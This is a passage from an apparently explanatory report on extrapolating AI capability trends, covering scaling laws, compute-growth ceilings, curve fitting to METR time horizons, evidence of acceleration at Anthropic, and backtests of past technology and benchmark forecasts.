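| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

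Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

The series misses much of the progress in capability. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet the ECI frontier rose by about 29 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro. Most of that progress came from reasoning and other post-training, which perplexity doesn't capture. The loss then fell steeply in 2026, so a line fitted at the end of 2025 would have missed the change. OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term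 research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work.

Comparing companies is harder still. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could make this comparison only because it had OpenAI's test data and used the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If two models both have a log-perplexity of 0.80, but the first uses tokens that average four bytes and the second five, the second predicts more text at each step. Dividing by ln 2 and by the bytes per token gives 0.29 and 0.23 bits per byte, so the second model is about 20% better. Microsoft suggests using this unit to compare companies. OpenAI changed tokenizers after GPT-4, which could distort the early part of its chart if it made no correction.

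### From training loss to a date

A scaling law connects the loss to compute:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the floor, the unpredictability that would remain even with a perfect model. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants estimated from training runs. For a law based on internet text, α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. If a developer divides compute optimally between *N* and *D*, the loss above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154, so halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute.

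OpenAI doesn't know the loss floor for its own data, and extrapolations depend heavily on it. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about twice the compute if the floor is 0, but about 42 times as much if it is 0.6. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, that reduction would take about ten weeks with the lower floor and 13 months with the higher one. The exponents behind these estimates may not suit OpenAI's code, but the example shows that a precise loss series isn't enough to predict a precise date.

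In 2023, Epoch AI's Direct Approach used a scaling law to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch assumed AI would be transformative if experts had to read a great deal of text to tell its scientific papers from human ones. The loss above the floor measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. The lower the loss, the more the judge must read, so Epoch could use the law to convert a required length of text into a required amount of compute.

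That conversion magnifies any uncertainty. Epoch's 80% range for the required length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. With the exponents above, this roughly 100-fold range corresponds to about 13 orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch also had to guess how much slower human judges are than ideal ones, and used a factor of about 53 from an internal poll. It then lowered the requirement because it regards the method as giving an upper bound.

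The rest of the forecast extends three trends:

effective compute = spending × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

In 2023, Epoch estimated that the largest training run cost about $61 million and that a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 operations, for a total of 2.4 × 10^25. The model projects spending, operations per dollar and an efficiency multiplier that starts at 1. It repeats the projection thousands of times with different values and counts how often the product of the three exceeds the requirement for transformative AI. The result was a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029. Epoch presented this as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its overall view.

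Extending the three factors is simple extrapolation. The forecast becomes a structural model when Epoch assumes that a certain amount of effective compute causes a certain capability, because no trend in the data shows this. The limits on growth are structural too. Epoch caps spending at a share of the world economy with the formula

capped value = limit × (1 − e^(−uncapped value / limit))

which barely changes spending at a tenth of the limit but cuts it by 37% when the uncapped value reaches the limit. Epoch still calls the model "fundamentally extrapolative", because it fixes the growth rates in advance. In Davidson's takeoff model, by contrast, AI progress can itself raise investment and speed up research.

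### How long fivefold growth can last

The time until a trend reaches a ceiling follows from the same calculation as the date of a time-horizon target:

years = ln(ceiling / current value) / ln(yearly growth factor)

An extrapolation to a ceiling must use the growth factor of the quantity that has the ceiling. Compute per dollar improves by about 1.49 times a year, so fivefold annual growth in compute needs spending to grow about 3.4 times a year. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports a similar figure from Epoch, with training costs growing 3.5 times a year since 2020. Power needs grow more slowly than compute because energy efficiency improves 1.34 times a year and training runs lengthen 1.5 times a year, which spreads the work over more time. Fivefold growth in compute therefore needs power to grow about 2.5 times a year.

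The spending limits in the table are 0.0137% and 1.46% of a $117 trillion world economy, the ends of Epoch's 80% range in the Direct Approach. The power limit is 10 gigawatts, roughly what all the world's AI chips needed in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The starting value of 1 gigawatt is only an illustration.

| Ceiling for one training run | Starting value | Growth per year | Years until the ceiling |
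|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | $61 million in 2023 | 3.5 times | 4.4 (2027) |
| $1.7 trillion | $61 million in 2023 | 3.5 times | 8.2 (2031) |
| 10 gigawatts, runs keep lengthening | 1 gigawatt | 2.5 times | 2.5 |
| 10 gigawatts, runs stay the same length | 1 gigawatt | 3.7 times | 1.7 |

The two spending limits differ by a factor of more than 100, but spending would reach them less than four years apart. At this pace, a tenfold larger budget adds only 1.8 years. So even if we are very unsure how much investors or governments will spend, we can be fairly confident that fivefold growth won't last through the 2030s, unless chips start getting cheaper much faster.

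The length of training runs may be a tighter limit. If a three-month run lengthens by a factor of 1.5 each year, it will take a full year after 3.4 years, and by then newer chips and algorithms would probably make it better to start again. Without longer runs, clusters must grow fivefold a year for training compute to do the same. If the world's computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the largest run's share of it must double every year. Starting from 5%, that share would reach 100% in a little over four years.

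If spending stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop, because cheaper chips would still let compute grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year. On Epoch's central estimates, capability would rise by about 0.36 units a year instead of 0.57, or roughly 9 ECI points instead of 14. That assumes algorithms keep improving at the same pace, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to test new ones.

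## Choosing the curve and detecting a change of pace

The capability trend would bend downwards if spending halted and upwards if AI sped up its own development. A forecaster has to decide whether the data already show such a bend. When the data cover few models, several curves usually fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Four curves through six models

Six models are enough to show the problem. They are the five from the earlier worked example and OpenAI's GPT-4 update of November 2023, which has a horizon of 3.6 minutes. The table gives four curves fitted to their horizons.

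| Curve | Value for Claude Opus 4.5 (measured: 320 minutes) | Forecast for February 5, 2026 | Forecast for December 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | 309 minutes | 7.4 hours | 39 hours |
| Two exponentials, with a trend break in 2024 | 357 minutes | 9.0 hours | 60 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 434 minutes | 13.3 hours | about 300 hours |
| Sigmoid | 319 minutes | 6.0 hours | 6.9 hours |

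The first curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The second uses one line for the two GPT-4 models and another for the four models of 2025. The third is a quadratic on the logarithmic scale, so its doubling time keeps shrinking, from 321 days at the release of GPT-4 to 86 days at the release of Opus 4.5. The sigmoid is the S-shaped logistic curve that forecasters also use for test scores, but here the ceiling is unknown, and the fit estimates it at just under seven hours.

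All four curves pass inside METR's interval for every 2025 model. By the end of 2026 the highest forecast is more than 40 times the lowest.

Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, which is closest to the quadratic's forecast. But METR's interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours and contains all four forecasts, so the measurement could not determine which curve forecasts best. METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview was more informative. It is over twice the sigmoid's ceiling, which is strong evidence against this sigmoid, though not against one with a higher ceiling.

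The sigmoid also differs from the other three curves in that it was fitted to minimize squared errors in minutes rather than in doublings. It fits better than the single exponential in minutes, with a typical error of about 8 minutes against 19. Its fit in doublings is very poor because it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four seconds instead of 3.5 minutes, an error that barely affects a fit in minutes.

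### Penalties and held-out data

A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit the past better, so a fair comparison has to charge for them. One common charge is the Akaike information criterion (AIC). For a least-squares fit it is

AIC = *n* × ln(*S* / *n*) + 2*k*

where *n* is the number of models, *S* is the sum of squared errors and *k* is the number of fitted parameters, including the size of the errors. Lower is better. For small datasets statisticians recommend a corrected version, AICc, which adds 2*k*(*k* + 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1).

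| Curve | *k* | *S*, in squared doublings | AIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | 3 | 1.73 | −1.4 | 10.6 |
| Faster than exponential | 4 | 1.00 | −2.8 | 37.2 |
| Two exponentials | 5 | 0.23 | −9.7 | undefined |

Two exponentials score clearly better than one on the ordinary AIC. The corrected version points to one exponential, and its formula for two involves dividing by zero because six models are too few for that many parameters. With a few dozen models, the two versions would nearly agree. Neither version accounts for the choice of break date, which a forecaster usually makes after looking at the chart.

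The alternative is to hold out some of the data, as in expanding-window cross-validation. The forecaster fits each curve to the AI models released up to some date, scores its predictions for later models, then moves the date forward and repeats. This imitates real forecasting, and a needlessly flexible curve tends to score worse because it has fitted noise in the early data.

A dozen models provide little evidence here either. If each curve needs five models to start with, only seven are left to predict, and those seven tests share most of their data. The test also favors the curve that predicts best over the next few months, when the candidate curves still give similar forecasts. In the six-model example, the forecasts from one and two exponentials differ by a factor of only 1.5 at the end of 2026, less than METR's usual uncertainty about a single model.

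### The sigmoid of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to 15 record-setting models from METR's older data, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had also considered a sigmoid, but placed its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on June 6, 2025, eight months before their preprint. They concluded that a plateau was about as plausible as continued exponential growth. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast.

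Ge and colleagues' sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The errors are calculated in minutes, but METR fitted its line to logarithms, so the comparison favours the sigmoid, and Ge and colleagues concede that it is unfair. A second model in the same paper shows how little the score means. It has six main parameters instead of three, yet its error is 204, mainly because it was fitted to predict passes and failures on individual tasks.

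The paper's causal argument is in that second model, which treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. The estimated inflection dates are November 21, 2024 for base models and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. A product of staggered sigmoids can look exponential for a long time, because a new technology starts improving quickly as the previous one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version, the growth rate falls steadily between the first inflection and the last, then goes to zero. On this view, exponential progress continues only while researchers keep finding breakthroughs as large as reasoning, and fitting a curve to past horizons can't predict whether they will.

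The simple sigmoid soon failed to match later models. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point and had a horizon of 138 minutes on METR's older tasks. Given the reported error, the curve can't be more than about 20 minutes from GPT-5's horizon, so its ceiling is at most about 5 hours 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the dataset, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks, within about half an hour of that limit. GPT-5's horizon is 1.55 times as long on METR's newer tasks, and raising the ceiling by the same factor gives a little over eight hours. The lower bound on Mythos Preview's horizon is about twice that.

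The two-technology model fit the data for longer, since its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then levels off. Reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks of about a work week suggest that progress had not levelled off by then.

METR's original exponential also did badly. Its central estimate that AI would reach a horizon of one working month in mid-2029 implies a horizon of just over two and a half hours in February 2026, less than a quarter of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. Ge and colleagues were right that the forecast was fragile, but progress was faster than forecast, not slower as they had proposed.

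### A break in 2024

Most other attempts have found that progress sped up. One forum analysis of METR's horizons compared a straight line, a quadratic and a line with one break, all on a logarithmic scale. The quadratic beat the straight line, and the broken line beat both by AIC. A software search placed the best break in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon.

Both horizons come from the same fitted success curves, so the two dates are not independent evidence. The dates also fall about half a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation if they are accurate. Part of the break could come from the measure itself. Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons between 2 and 30 minutes rise quickly with little gain in ability, and the leading models were passing through that range in 2024.

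Epoch AI made the most careful comparison in April 2026. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML. To each it fitted eight curves:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with at most one break, at a date the software chooses
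- five smooth curves that accelerate, from a very gentle one to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

Epoch then ran expanding-window cross-validation and ranked the curves by their average error over the following six months. It prepared the data in four ways, such as by keeping only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies. It also checked whether dropping any one model, or any block covering a tenth of the days, would change which curve ranked first. The broad conclusions held throughout.

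On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. In Epoch AI's ECI table, for example, the best non-reasoning model in December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.16, while OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released the same month, scored 142.67. At the non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year, closing that gap would take about 15 months.

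WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can train models on such tasks directly. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

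The evidence that progress sped up is therefore good for checkable tasks and thin for others. The evidence for any particular curve is weaker, since several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines on each individual measure, and Epoch says it can't determine a growth rate. Cross-validation doesn't remove hindsight, because Epoch already knew in 2026 that reasoning models had changed the trend and included that split among its candidates. A forecaster using the same method in June 2024 would have had no reasoning models to fit, and so no grounds for drawing a second line.

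### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a second, later change of pace at one company. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI includes non-public tests and unreleased Anthropic models.

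METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of earlier progress in one year. This is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Using evidence besides the index as well, METR judges the overall pace to be about twice that between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

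The interval assumes that METR set up the analysis correctly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable set-ups, so the choice of method matters more at the low end than statistical noise. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later growth look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

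METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the pace has doubled, other causes would have raised it by about a fifth. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR gave these estimates very little weight, because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

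Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removal makes METR's work harder to verify. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's team also disagreed about the evidence. The growth in the index is better supported, because METR published the chart and readers have redrawn it.

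### One jump or a steeper slope

Mythos Preview is larger than Anthropic's earlier models. By the company's figures, it scored 5.8 points above the trend line through its predecessors, about five months of progress, while Opus 4.7, a smaller model released later, scored only 1.0 point above the line. A jump like this can make a slope look steeper. Suppose a company's scores rise by 15 points a year, plus one jump of 6 points in the middle of the last year. A line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year rises by 24 points, 1.6 times the underlying rate.

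dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The data fit this well, with a slope after the jump 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the stronger model, raises the ratio to 1.69. A jump alone doesn't fit, so dprkay accepts that the pace has increased and suspects that it reached twice the old rate only recently, after running at about 1.5 times for much of 2026. The error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could also be noise.

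These two readings give similar forecasts one year ahead. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier rate at about 15. A slope 1.63 times the earlier one rises by about 25 points a year, so the forecasts differ by about 4 points after a year. A jump with no change of slope would have put the forecast 14 points below METR's line.

The cause of the break is also disputed. *Claude Mythos #3*, a newsletter post, quotes Anthropic's statement when it announced Mythos Preview that the gains it could identify came from human research. The post also reports Naam's objection that Anthropic had only moved from behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead, so the trend across all developers had not sped up. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers supports part of that objection.

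nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments running since 2024, offers an explanation that needs no AI assistance. In the public ECI data, the break of 2024 was really OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no speed-up at that time. Anthropic's own break came in late 2025, and it was about as large. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, so Anthropic may simply have got its gains from large-scale training in reasoning a year later.

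Both explanations fit the data so far. If AI assistance is driving the growth, the slope should keep rising as the assistants improve, and it should also rise at other companies that use similar assistants. If Anthropic was catching up, its slope should stay near 29 points a year or fall back.

Combining companies' figures can also create a change of pace that none of the companies had. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds this in revenue, where the leading AI companies' combined total grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of 10, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. If one company grows threefold every year from $10 billion and another tenfold from $1 billion, their total grows by factors of 3.6, 4.8 and 6.7 in successive years, although neither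 company has sped up. A frontier series likewise steepens when a company with a steeper trend overtakes the leader.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the trend more than its current value. They could notice a larger change in slope sooner. If the ECI's rate of increase for reasoning models doubled, the frontier would take about eight weeks to rise more than 2.2 points above the old trend line, further above it than any earlier model. If the rate increased by 30%, this would take about six months. A jump of 3 points would cross the same threshold immediately, but only later models would show whether the slope had also changed.

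### Extending a trend without knowing its cause

The data rarely show which curve is right, so some forecasters ask how long a trend usually lasts. Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but objects to assuming it will do so just as someone is analysing it. He gives examples of official forecasts that kept predicting a bend that didn't arrive, including United Nations projections of falling birth rates and repeated forecasts of solar installations. He puts the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues at the top of his list.

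For a process that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The calculation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let *u* be the share of its life that has passed, which is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted *T* years has a total life of *T*/*u*. It ends within the next *t* years if *T*/*u* is less than *T* + *t*, so *u* must be greater than *T* / (*T* + *t*). The chance of that is

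*P* = *t* / (*T* + *t*)

If the trend started in 2019, *T* is 7, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance that it ends within seven years is 50%. Seven years is therefore the median wait, although Alexander calls it the average. The average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends would last extremely long.

The answer depends on which trend one has in mind:

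| Trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute since 2010 | 16 | 11% |
| AI progress since 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| The faster ECI trend since April 2024 | 2.5 | 44% |
| Anthropic's faster trend since October 2025 | 1 | 67% |

Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape. By that standard the count should restart in 2024, which doubles his 22%. His figure works for the looser claim that AI will keep improving quickly, but a forecaster who extends a particular slope needs the shorter period. The formula also doesn't predict what follows the end of a trend, and the slope that METR measured from 2019 was followed by a faster one.

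The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people begin to study a trend once it has become impressive, which may be late in its life. Alexander also offers the rule only for complete ignorance, and we aren't completely ignorant about AI. We know that training runs can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips forever. A known limit overrides the rule, so we shouldn't expect a trend to continue past it, however long the trend has already lasted.

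His critics go much further and say that a trend without a causal explanation is no evidence about the future. One of their examples is Anthropic's revenue, which grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion a year. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the output of the world economy. Another is the stock market, where buying the shares that rose most over the past three years does not reliably beat the market over the next three.

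The revenue example shows that a trend can't run past a limit, which Alexander doesn't dispute, but it is little help in predicting next year. The comparison with shares is weaker, because share prices already include what traders expect. If an upward trend were predictable, traders would buy until it disappeared, and nothing comparable removes a trend from benchmark scores.

A trend can also have predictive value without a causal explanation. GPT-6 Astra's score was about two points from the value predicted by extending the ECI line through earlier reasoning models. That is a single forecast over three months, but a method with no predictive value would rarely come that close. A causal explanation doesn't guarantee a better forecast, either. Ge and colleagues had a reasonable explanation for their forecast, that base models had levelled off and reasoning would follow, but their simple sigmoid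 failed almost immediately.

The critics have a stronger case over longer periods, where the result depends on breaks in the trend that the past data don't contain. Over those periods, the cause of the present slope matters even when forecasters agree on the slope itself. A straight line through Anthropic's last year is probably too low for 2028 if its speed-up came from AI assistance, but may be too high if the speed-up came from a late start on reasoning.

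## How past extrapolations turned out

Researchers have tested trend extrapolation more thoroughly on the costs of ordinary products than on AI. These tests cover decades of data on transistors, plastics, solar panels and milk, so they give a first idea of how wrong a forecast is likely to be.

### Forecasting the cost of other technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast the costs of 53 technologies from many past dates. Each time they used only the data available at that date, then compared the forecast with what followed. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

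*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *μ* is the drift, the average change per year, and *n* is a random shock. In a random walk, each year starts from the previous year's actual cost, so shocks accumulate. With an ordinary trend line, the cost is expected to be back near the line the year after a shock. The random walk forecast is the latest value plus the drift times the number of years ahead, and the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values in the data.

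If the forecaster has *m* yearly changes and forecasts *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

in units of the squared size of a typical yearly shock. The *τ* in the brackets comes from future shocks. The *τ*²/*m* comes from the error in the drift, which the forecast repeats every year. The table gives the square root of this formula for a short and a longer history.

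| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | With 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 shocks | 1.1 shocks |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on five yearly changes. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The best-fitting explanation was that shocks partly carry over, so an unusually good year tends to precede another good one. There was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast beyond 11 years. Using more years of past data reduced the errors, up to 16 years, the most they could test properly.

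They also found that starting from the latest value gives better forecasts on average than starting from a fitted line, especially over short periods. This somewhat supports starting a time-horizon forecast from the newest model. But a product's cost is usually known fairly accurately, while METR's estimate for a single model can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The backtest uses some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop.

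Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies. The two best known are the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two rules give nearly the same forecast when production grows exponentially, as it usually did. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two rules' forecasts were usually both too high or both too low.

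A rule that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from their comparison. Among the remaining rules, the choice of rule mattered about a tenth as much as the choice of technology.

AI could well be one of the harder technologies to predict, because in Farmer and Lafond's data, costs that fell faster were also less predictable. A typical yearly shock was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. The fastest improver, DNA sequencing, had a rate of 0.84 and a typical shock of 0.83, enough to change the cost by a factor of 2.3 in one year.

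### Early contests on benchmark scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI benchmark scores through the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first round went badly:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
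| MMLU (school to professional exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Google's Minerva model achieved the MATH score, which became public on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH if the deadline had been one day earlier.

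Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored the next round, for which he had registered his own forecasts in July 2022. The results for June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, and their median MMLU forecast in the summer of 2022 was around 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt calculated could already be reached by combining two existing techniques.

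Extrapolating the trend alone would also have given a wrong forecast for MATH. The only trend available in July 2022 was the jump from 6.9% to 50.3% in under a year, and extending it on the logit scale gives about 95% for June 2023. Steinhardt looked at trends but also listed possible sources of improvement, such as more training on mathematics and better prompting, and estimated how much each might add. Most of these improvements happened, but he forgot that new models would be trained on more data and that a new model could have less specialised training than the old one.

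The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same two benchmarks in a 2022 tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. In their first forecasts, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%. Many had missed that Minerva had already reached 50%. The experts' final median was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's, but with a narrower range. The questions were about 2024, so Steinhardt could only compare the answers with Metaculus forecasts from August 2023. Those forecasts gave a 50% chance that MMLU scores would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that they would exceed the experts'.

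In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI fitted benchmark scores to training compute instead of dates and predicted the scores of models trained with ten times more compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. Averaging cancels much of the noise in single tasks, which is also a reason to extrapolate an index. Using Owen's method to predict when models will reach a given score also requires a forecast of compute.

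### The survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI published the results. Most of those with professional or academic experience in AI had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were fairly good:

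| Benchmark | Best score around the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result. But the respondents all forecast the same five numbers, so their hundreds of intervals are much weaker evidence of skill than forecasts of hundreds of different numbers would be.

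The largest miss was on Cybench. The respondents' written reasons suggest this was because many of them argued from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending existing trends, or thought that companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the near-maximum that respondents expected. Epoch doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because other analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found faulty tests in at least 16% of the full set of problems, so they may explain more of the shortfall than Epoch thought.

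FrontierMath shows how one new score can mislead forecasters. OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to about 24% within a month of the benchmark's release. Forecasts made before o3's result were far too low, and later ones were somewhat too high. Epoch's analyst expected a score clearly above 50% and thought 75% reasonable, based partly on simulations from the little data available. The 24% score those later forecasts started from was also doubtful, because it came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch's best measurement of o3 was 18.7%.

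The survey's forecast of AI company revenue was much worse. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the actual figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This outdated starting figure accounts for about half of the error, a factor of 1.36. The remaining factor of 1.40 came from underestimating growth, since the median implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times and it grew 4.75 times.

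### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

METR's first paper on time horizons, from March 2025, contains the best-known extrapolation in AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour in February 2025. Extrapolating from that with a doubling time of 207 days gives a horizon of 3.2 hours on February 5, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured that model's horizon at about 12 hours, 3.8 times the extrapolated value.

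METR had by then replaced its original tasks with a larger set, but this explains little of the forecast's error. METR measured the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on both sets. It was 4.8 hours on the old tasks, almost twice the 2.5 hours forecast for that date, and 5.3 hours on the new ones.

Noise explains more of the miss. Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7.2 hours if METR's published tasks are excluded, and to 7.6 hours after an adjustment for errors in the human times. Measured in doublings, either figure would reduce the miss by between a third and two fifths. Most of the rest comes from predicting too slow a trend. To reach 12 hours, the horizon had to double every 97 days, far below the paper's interval of 166 to 240 days.

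The forecast error is not extraordinary by the standards of other fast-improving technologies. Farmer and Lafond's relationship between how fast a technology improves and how noisy its progress is implies a typical error of a factor of about 2.5 over this period, even if the forecaster knows the true average rate of improvement. The comparison is rough because it applies their result to a technology that improves faster than any in their data, and to time horizons rather than costs.

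*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post by a METR researcher, extended the long-run trend, which reaches a one-month horizon by the end of 2029, and the faster trend since 2024, which reaches it by the end of 2027. The researcher correctly expected the faster trend to fit future models better. But even the faster forecast was too slow. Counting back from the end of 2027 at four months per doubling gives about three hours for February 2026, which is shorter than the horizon actually measured.

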